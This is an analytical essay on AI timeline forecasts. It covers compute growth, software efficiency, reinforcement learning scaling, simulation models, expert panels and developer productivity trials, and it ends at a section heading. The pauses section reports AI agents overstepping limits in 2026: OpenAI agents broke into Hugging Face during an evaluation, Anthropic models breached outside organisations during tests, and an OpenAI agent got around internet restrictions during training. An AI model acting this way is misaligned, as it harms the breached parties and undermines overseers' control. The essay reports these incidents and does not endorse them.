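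Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than nine months make little economic sense, and expects leading systems to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless companies added chips faster.

### The extra software progress needed

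If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute, their product, grows 15-fold. If compute growth then falls to twofold, efficiency must grow 7.5-fold a year to maintain that pace. Efficiency would then have to double about 2.9 times a year instead of 1.6, or about 1.8 times as often.

Threefold is one of several estimates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate about 3.5-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and a more recent estimate that Cunningham and colleagues discuss is about tenfold. The table shows how much software progress would have to speed up in each case.

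| Yearly growth in efficiency now | Yearly growth in effective compute now | Speedup needed if compute grows 3.6-fold | Speedup needed if compute grows twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 3.5-fold | 17.5-fold | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |

The higher the estimate of software progress, the less a compute slowdown matters. But even in the most favourable row, software research would need to become 40% faster to make up for compute only doubling each year. Human researchers are unlikely to do this alone, because laboratories can't add researchers quickly and ideas are probably getting harder to find. Even a steady trend after 2027 may therefore depend on AI doing more of the research.

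AI's present contribution doesn't count towards the speedup needed to replace missing compute, because the trend that forecasters extrapolate already includes it. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that AI was making overall progress about 1.2 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Without additional help, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of 15-fold, on the threefold estimate. Progress would be about two thirds as fast as today, and a time horizon that now doubles every four months would double every six. This assumes that scarcer compute wouldn't slow software research, even though researchers need compute for experiments.

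### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that progress in algorithms depends entirely on experiment compute. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to the same equation as in the basic growth model, with experiment compute in place of labour. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate *g*, efficiency eventually grows at (*λ*/*β*)*g*, and the time horizon grows at

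*γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*)*g*,

where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If *γ*, *λ* and *β* stay constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. The model rules out a software explosion by assumption, because extra researchers, whether human or AI, contribute nothing without more compute.

To test whether *γ* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, since models in the same family use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with training compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, though less so after a correction for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. The researchers don't consider this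 evidence decisive, as it covers only two families. They also estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030. In that projection, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. As a result, the 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is further from one month when the slowdown begins.

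Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI could raise research labour much faster than hiring does. With Whitfill and colleagues' values, effective labour would have to grow roughly 5.5-fold a year to offset halved compute growth, compared with 1.6-fold growth in OpenAI's staff. Even this estimate assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily, which is uncertain.

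Time horizons have grown faster than the forecast's baseline assumption of one doubling every seven months. At that pace, they would have grown from GPT-5's three and a half hours in August 2025 to 16 hours in about November 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in April 2026.

OpenAI's plans up to 2027, by contrast, still look much like the projection. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times its 2025 spending, and to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. If chips keep becoming more energy-efficient at the 2023–2025 rate, its compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year, down from fourfold. These plans therefore imply a mild slowdown before 2028, and a larger one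 could still follow.

The faster the time horizon grows before 2028, the less the later slowdown delays a nearby threshold. The forecast's dates imply that each doubling takes roughly three to four times as long after 2028 as before. If the 80% horizon starts at Mythos Preview's level and doubles every four months until the start of 2028, then every 16 months afterwards, it would reach a work-month in September 2028, six months later than with no slowdown. It would reach a work-year in mid-2033 instead of May 2029. If doublings instead took seven months before 2028 and 28 months afterwards, the work-month would be delayed by almost five years, from August 2029 to mid-2034.

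Whether the faster pace can last until 2028 depends partly on how much of it came from a temporary source.

### Reinforcement learning and the cost of use

Ord thinks one such source is reinforcement learning. When developers began training models to reason in 2024, reinforcement learning used little compute, so they could multiply that compute many times without raising the total cost much. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published results that 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as letting the model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. Such increases soon become impractical once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget.

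In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord estimated that developers could increase this compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that. He therefore expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He suggested that scaling might matter about half as much as before, but did not predict that progress would halve in speed. He also left open whether somebody would find a new way to use more compute.

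Progress during 2026 can't show whether Ord is right, because he expected at most a small slowdown that year. The Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising by about 14 points a year in November.

If reinforcement learning runs out of easy gains, further progress would have to come largely from models that reason for longer, which makes every use more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to this part of Ord's argument. It estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch also considers the data behind the 10,000-fold estimate thin, because the published charts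 contain few points, and adds that newer training methods may give better returns.

The reply is more convincing about the cost of using existing abilities than about the effort needed to create new ones. A task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it might cost $500 two years later, but the first success may still require a lot of compute. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so costs may have fallen less than benchmarks suggest. For transformative AI, high running costs might delay widespread use by a year or two without changing when the capability first appears.

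Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain most of the recent growth in time horizons. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, capped spending on AI for each task at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Even with the cap at one thirty-second of that cost, horizons doubled about every three months. This is good evidence that affordable models have improved quickly too. It is weaker evidence against Ord's forecast for 2027, because the gains could have come from reinforcement learning while it was cheap to expand.

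### Pauses and proposals to slow down

AI companies can also slow down on purpose. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations during tests, and the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

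A larger pause followed in September, after an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The company also shelved a model planned for October.

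A two-week pause delays a distant date by two weeks at most, and by less if researchers use the time to plan experiments or fix problems that would have held them up later. Stopping all training of the best models matters more, but rivals can keep training theirs. Competition also makes long pauses hard to sustain. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

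Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to address this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed that laboratories admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But evaluators don't slow progress by themselves, so the proposal would affect timelines mainly through the other two steps, which require rivals to agree.

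Some of the people whose agreement would matter most opposed slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to, although Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety and security reasons (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). The accord he and six technology companies signed that month covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A month later, the largest data-centre builders were still planning to spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald considered $1 trillion likely unless the industry adopted some serious "pacing".

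### Leicht on self-limiting progress

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, expects faster AI progress to meet more resistance, and *Homeostatic AI Progress* gives three reasons. Laboratories that grow very quickly into product companies may lose the culture that made them innovative. Better models attract more users, who need computing power that would otherwise go to research. Sudden changes to jobs and daily life provoke a stronger political backlash than gradual ones. Leicht contrasts the mechanisation of weaving, which led to violent uprisings, with the slower mechanisation of agriculture, which gave workers and institutions more time to adapt.

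There is some evidence that research and serving users compete for compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between them in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. But its total compute more than quadrupled in 2025, so it still had much more for research than before. More efficient software also eases the conflict. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Leicht doubts that efficiency gains will be enough, because customers with important work want the best model and demand may grow even faster.

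His political forecast has held up less well so far. He thought it extremely likely that the Trump administration would crack down if AI disrupted the labour market, but in autumn 2026 it was still resisting restrictions. There had not yet been large-scale job losses to test the forecast fully. OpenAI and Anthropic paused because agents broke out of their test environments, a cause he doesn't list. The pauses still fit his broader argument, since more capable agents caused more serious incidents and the companies responded by slowing down.

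Leicht acknowledges that AI could weaken these limits by accelerating research, making chip production more efficient or helping institutions adapt. He finds a software explosion unlikely, but says readers who expect one may not find his argument persuasive. He does not estimate how long the delay would be. If resistance increases with speed, though, it should reduce explosive growth more than steady growth, which would weaken forecasts that rely on an explosion more than those that don't.

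### Half the pace

The table shows how many years transformative AI would take to arrive if scarce compute, rising costs and deliberate restraint together halved the pace of progress. The starting forecasts are two and ten years at a steady pace.

| Slowdown | Originally two years away | Originally ten years away |
|---|---|---|
| Half pace from now on | 4 | 20 |
| Half pace starting in one year | 3 | 19 |
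| Half pace for two years, then full pace again | 3 | 11 |

A forecaster who expects transformative AI in two years still has a short timeline in every row. If it is ten years away at today's pace, it can arrive within five only if progress averages twice that pace. If limits on inputs halve the pace, AI's contribution to research has to make progress four times as fast as it would otherwise be.

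## Forecasts: simulation models and expert panels

To test whether an early date depends on accelerating growth, forecasters can remove the acceleration from a model and see how far the date moves. Several people have done this with the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In one test, removing a source of acceleration delayed the automation of coding by about five years, but assuming a faster steady trend moved the date four years earlier again. Expert panels help less because experts are usually asked when AI will reach a threshold, not how fast it will progress along the way.

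### From time horizons to a date

The group's first timelines model, which came out with *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder. This is an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extends METR's trend and needs five inputs:

- the 80% time horizon of the best model at the start, which was 15 minutes
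- the horizon that a superhuman coder would need
- the length of the next doubling, with a median of 4.5 months
- a difficulty factor, *d*, which makes each doubling easier or harder than the last
- the speedup that AI gives to AI research, which grows as AI approaches the superhuman coder.

If the first doubling takes *t* months, the second takes *dt* and the third *d*²*t*, so *n* doublings take

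*t*(1 − *d*^*n*)/(1 − *d*).

When *d* is 1, growth is exponential and the total is *nt*. When *d* is below 1, growth is superexponential and the horizon becomes infinite after *t*/(1 − *d*) months. Strictly, *d* applies to the effective compute that each doubling requires, so doublings also come sooner if AI speeds up research and later if companies run short of chips. The authors gave superexponential growth a 45% weight, with *d* at 0.9. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

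The pseudonymous physicist titotal noticed that the starting horizon does not appear in this result. The horizon would become infinite on the same date whether AI could now do 15 minutes of work or 15 nanoseconds. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. The answer is reasonable, but it makes a forecast of this kind depend heavily on two numbers, the present doubling time and *d*, and only the doubling time comes from data.

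titotal also found a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could replace programmers. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code made research about 3.1 times as fast, when Lifland had intended 1.9. Correcting this alone delayed the median date by nine months. After further corrections, some of them prompted by another critic, the median on Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

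The December 2025 model replaced the old one and continues past the automation of coding. It starts with an automated coder that could replace a company's entire coding staff. AI then has to match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Once it does, AI can do all the research on its own software. In every stage of the model, research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, and ideas get harder to find.

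With median inputs, the new model reaches a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the superexponential version of the old one. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to AI helping less before coding is automated, because the old model neglected diminishing returns and overestimated how much AI would speed up research at that stage. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for experiment compute, and revised inputs each account for about one more year. Most of the delay came from changes to the model, including a fuller account of the limiting forces, and relatively little came from new evidence about AI.

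### Why time horizons might have to accelerate

The main argument given for a *d* below 1 does not rely on AI speeding up research. Suppose AI eventually becomes better than people at coding tasks of every length. Its time horizon is then infinite, because there is no length at which it starts to fail. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system arrives on any particular date, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point before then. METR made the same argument when it introduced the time-horizon measure.

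They also argue that a two-minute task differs from a one-minute task mostly in the knowledge it requires, while a 2,000-year project differs from a 1,000-year one mostly in how much planning and correction of mistakes it involves. Somebody who can do that for 1,000 years can probably do it for 2,000. Lifland guessed how hard successive doublings are before checking what *d* would follow. His guesses implied a *d* of about 0.93 between hours and weeks, and about 0.7 between weeks and years. He settled on 0.92 for the model, partly because 0.7 fits past data badly.

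Neither argument shows when the acceleration begins. Lifland expects it to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, but growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AI surpasses people at tasks of every length. The argument from infinity also assumes that present methods can lead to superintelligence. If exponential growth can't produce an infinite horizon, one could equally conclude that AI on its present path won't reach superintelligence.

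The past data do not settle whether growth is superexponential. titotal thought that the faster growth since 2024 was probably a blip or the start of a new, faster exponential. The authors agree that it is weak evidence for a superexponential, but consider it equally weak evidence against one. Kokotajlo leans towards Ord's explanation, that reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* challenges the idea that a superhuman system would have an infinite horizon. Long tasks are difficult partly because they require insight, which greater intelligence helps with, and partly because they have many steps, any of which can go wrong at random. If every step carries even a small risk of an error that the system can't recover from, its chance of success falls towards zero as tasks get longer. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per hour of work, for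 example, a system has an 80% chance of completing about 2,200 hours, slightly more than a work-year. Halving the risk doubles the horizon, so if the risk halved at regular intervals, the horizon would grow at an ordinary exponential rate.

The authors considered randomness and reply that a fast enough system can try again. A person sped up a hundredfold could make 100 attempts in the time others take for one. If each independent attempt had a 2% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. This works only if the system can tell which attempt succeeded. It usually can when a program has to pass a test, but often can't when the task is to decide which research question matters. The case for acceleration is therefore strongest for work that a computer can check, where horizons are already longest.

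### Removing the acceleration

How much *d* matters depends on how long a horizon the automated coder needs, which forecasters are very unsure about. Kokotajlo has asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 and compares steady growth with a *d* of 0.92, which makes each doubling 8% shorter than the last.

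| 80% horizon required | Steady, 4 months per doubling | First takes 4 months, later ones shorten | Steady, 7 months per doubling | First takes 7 months, later ones shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | March 2028 | November 2027 | August 2029 | January 2029 |
| One work-year | May 2029 | July 2028 | September 2031 | March 2030 |
| Three work-years | December 2029 | October 2028 | August 2032 | August 2030 |
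| 100 work-years | August 2031 | May 2029 | August 2035 | August 2031 |

At the four-month pace, every date falls within five years of late 2026, with or without acceleration. Removing acceleration delays the date by four months if the requirement is one work-month and by more than two years if it is 100 work-years. At the seven-month pace, a forecaster who thinks the automated coder needs three work-years or more must assume acceleration to get a short timeline.

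The full models show the same pattern with larger delays. In the *AI 2027* model, changing from superexponential to exponential growth moved the forecast for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to September 2028. Kokotajlo repeated the test on the December 2025 model with his own inputs, and the change delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, in line with the recent trend, the forecast moved to 2030, still without any built-in acceleration.

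Counting doublings gives a rough check on these results. In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, and Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need a horizon of three years. That is 13.7 doublings, which would take until early 2032 at his earlier estimate of 5.5 months per doubling, or until mid-2030 at four months. The full model probably gives 2034 instead of 2032 because it assumes compute and staff will grow more slowly in later years.

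Other people's tests gave later dates. One user of the public version reported that setting *d* to 1 moved the automated coder to 2042. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports a similar test that moved superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to reproduce an explosion in 2027, the same change moved superintelligence from December 2027 to November 2034. The 2042 date is compatible with Kokotajlo's 2034 because the date also depends on the other inputs. If many doublings remain when compute growth slows, each takes much longer, and small differences in the inputs can move the date by many years.

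The 2042 result is also out of date. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With those changes and Mythos Preview's longer horizon, the date from the rough exponential extrapolation moves from early 2032 to May 2029. The same changes would move the 2042 result years earlier, though it would still be later than the result of the accelerating run.

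### Removing the AI researchers

Setting *d* to 1 removes only the acceleration built into time horizons. AI still speeds up research in those runs, so they don't show what would happen without recursive self-improvement. That is easier to test with the smaller model Thomas Kwa built for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He built it partly because he thought the larger model was too sensitive to *d*, which he said could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

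Kwa's model has eight parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. The growth rate of software efficiency *S* is proportional to

(*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* · *C*^*ζ* · *S*^(−*β*),

where *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks, so if AI can do three quarters of them, each person counts for four. The share *f* rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100%. Kwa made these assumptions deliberately conservative, and they rule out superexponential growth unless the inputs themselves grow superexponentially.

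Even so, the median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. By 2035, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output, which Kwa calls "clearly transformative". Software efficiency grows very fast in these simulations, but at a gradually falling rate, so in this model early automation is compatible with slowing software progress.

The equation also lets us hold AI's help constant. The table shows the approximate date of 99% automation with every parameter at the midpoint of Kwa's range. In the second row, AI's boost to research stays at its January 2026 level, when AI did the equivalent of three eighths of the tasks. In the last column, compute grows by only 25% a year from 2029, whereas Kwa assumes it roughly doubles each year at first, with growth then slowing gradually.

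| | Compute grows as Kwa expects | Compute grows 25% a year from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's boost to research keeps growing | Early 2033 | Start of 2038 |
| AI's boost stays at its January 2026 level | Late 2033 | Start of 2040 |

Without any further boost from AI, the date is only about nine months later. Slower growth in compute delays it by five years, even with the boost. AI research labour matters more when compute is scarce, because progress takes longer and the boost has more time to build up, but it only shortens the delay from seven years to five.

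This result depends on how Kwa weights labour. In his ranges, labour accounts for 12% to 35% of the combined effect of labour and compute. At the midpoint, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research less than three times as fast. The model also leaves out research taste. If AI became much better than people at choosing experiments, the same compute would produce more progress, and Kwa warns that growth after full automation could then be faster than he predicts. He wrote the model in about 15 hours and describes the parameters as educated guesses. He also claims more broadly that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down. That claim still assumes that the automation of AI research roughly follows an S-curve in effective compute.

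### The 2026 revisions

The April update moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group now defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Such a system would not necessarily transform the economy. What the group calls top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is closer to transformative AI. The medians for that also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

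In August, the AI Futures Project added two ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive without using time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 would take that part 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

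This is a steady extrapolation, so it is a good test of whether the date depends on acceleration. The forecast is fairly robust to errors in the estimate of today's uplift. If the true value is 1.2, the date moves to May 2029, and at 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, it moves to April 2030. The doubling time is less certain, since it comes partly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff rated their own productivity. If uplift is 1.04 and the part above 1 doubles every ten months, the automated coder arrives in early 2034.

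The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and the methods share most of their equations. The group says it may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views, although it tried to choose them before looking at the results. In August, the group added estimates from a third forecaster, who lowered the model's probabilities to allow for unknown obstacles. He puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

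The group has also graded *AI 2027* against events. In April it estimated that the real world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70–90%, after dropping some older predictions from the comparison. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. These grades are some evidence for an early date but very little for an explosion, because the scenario's explosion comes after its first year and a half, and a steady exponential could also have produced the fast progress before then. By August, some of the scenario's other predictions had failed, including that China would merge its AI projects and prioritize acquiring compute.

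All these dates now assume that progress is as fast as technically possible, so pauses like those at OpenAI and Anthropic would make the real dates later than the published ones. In earlier forecasts, the group had not said clearly whether it allowed for deliberate slowdowns.

### Expert panels

Panels of experts give much later dates, but their answers vary with the wording of the question. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2023. According to AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task without help, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because occupations consist of tasks. The answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or by what year it would reach a given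 probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute published newer figures in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It counts AI as AGI only if it is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The dates would be later without that assumption. An 80% chance of AGI this century, and an even chance of it by 2050 if it comes, give only about a 40% chance by 2050.

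Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, are earlier. In July 2026 they put "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. The second question requires AI to pass harder tests, so the difference in definitions may explain much of the four-year gap. Neither date is directly comparable with the institute's, which requires AI to beat strong professionals in every non-physical job.

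These medians can't show whether forecasters expect an explosion. Somebody who answers 2032 might be extending the present trend, or might expect slow progress until 2030 and a sudden acceleration afterwards. A survey would also need a question about the pace of progress. In its August 2025 study, METR asked forecasters whether growth in effective compute would triple. That question only covered the period up to 2029, so the answers are little evidence of what those forecasters expect once AI can do all the research.

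Experts may also be too slow to revise their views. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to make the panels' dates earlier, but not necessarily as early as those in the simulations. Experts could underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that the scores exaggerate how useful AI is in ordinary jobs.

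Some prominent researchers now expect AI to automate research much earlier. In September 2026 a paper by more than 20 of them, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, discussed the possibility that AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026), the paper bases that date on "some tentative extrapolations". Progress wouldn't have to accelerate to meet that date. If time horizons double every four months, AI could do a three-month, well-specified software project half the time by December 2027 and 80% of the time by September 2028. Real research projects are messier than METR's tasks, so mid-2028 is an early date for automating them even if the trend holds.

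### How forecasters combine date and shape

Kokotajlo expects both an early date and an intelligence explosion. In December 2025, his intuition was that events would follow roughly the sequence in *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later. He also thought that AI might accelerate research dramatically before it could learn continuously or from as few examples as people do, and that it would then help find those breakthroughs. His own test showed that his forecast for the automated coder can hold without built-in acceleration, but his forecast for what follows depends on it much more.

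Even in his group's model, an explosion after full automation is far from certain. With Lifland's median inputs, if better research taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the last. That corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8, whereas the *AI 2027* model used values of 1.6 and 2.8. Successive doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, but growing compute can still lead to superintelligence in the others. After raising the model's odds to account for things it omits, such as automated chip production, Lifland put a 30% chance on superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and 60% within three years.

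Noah Smith accepts an early date without relying on an intelligence explosion. In Noahpinion in November 2026, he points out that in about three years AI went from being unable to add numbers reliably to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. He also argues that steady progress can have sudden economic effects. Companies tend to adopt a technology once it is useful enough to pay for itself, and productivity in that line of work then rises quickly for a short time. He cites research that found this pattern with electrification and with computer-controlled machines. Steady gains in AI capability could produce many such jumps as AI crosses that threshold in one occupation after another.

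Smith's argument shows why an explosion may be unnecessary, but it assumes that the present pace will carry over to most kinds of work, including robotics. The evidence for that is much weaker than for software and mathematics. Smith also underrates the difference in how long governments and companies would have to respond to each change, which would be several years under steady progress but might be months in an explosion.

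A third combination, early AGI with slow economic change, becomes more likely if AI's abilities remain uneven. Within several years, AI could be far better than people at mathematics and programming but still worse at most office jobs. Economic growth might then stay below 10% a year even if AI is very productive. A forecaster who commented on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expects something similar on a smaller scale, with an automated coder sooner than Lifland does but top-expert-dominating AI later. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes Ord's view, which could explain such a gap, that coding may not be what limits AI research because researchers also have to spot important conceptual problems and invent new architectures. Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion.

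Long timelines don't rule out an explosion either. In the AI Futures Model, fast takeoffs tend to go with early dates, because the same inputs make AI useful for research both before and after it automates coding. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% then accelerate more sharply than the *AI 2027* model did, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo is unsure about this link. He suggests that if the crucial breakthrough takes decades, companies will have accumulated so many chips by then that the first system to achieve it could improve extremely fast.

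## Tests and workplace studies of AI doing research

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development often estimate its current effect from people's impressions of their own productivity. Experiments and workplace records are better evidence. They show that AI produces very large gains on tasks that a computer can score and smaller gains in finished software, but so far has little ability to complete an open-ended research project alone.

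### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks from mature open-source projects on which the developers had worked for an average of five years. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, and when AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

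Those models are long out of date, and people who know a project that well have less to gain from help. But it still matters that the developers misjudged their own speed, because much of the later evidence comes from staff estimating their own gains.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

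METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours without AI and two with it, and such tasks would have raised the average. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much.

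Other methods have the opposite bias. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026 to estimate that they finished the tasks they gave to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have alone. It treats this as a soft upper limit on their real gain because people choose which tasks to give to AI, and they would never have done some of those tasks by hand. An interactive chart that a researcher builds with AI in minutes might have taken a day by hand, but it may not be worth a day's work. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much more value they created with AI, not how much faster they worked. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, but there are reasons to doubt gains of that size.

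### Research tasks with a fixed score

AI has improved most clearly where a computer can score the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

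Comparing the models with each other and with the human is more informative than the multiple itself. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it isn't a speedup of real training. Engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code that trains a company's best models.

In a second test, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents more freedom. It asked them to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety, and they designed every experiment themselves. Methods were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had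 chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

### Two rejected papers

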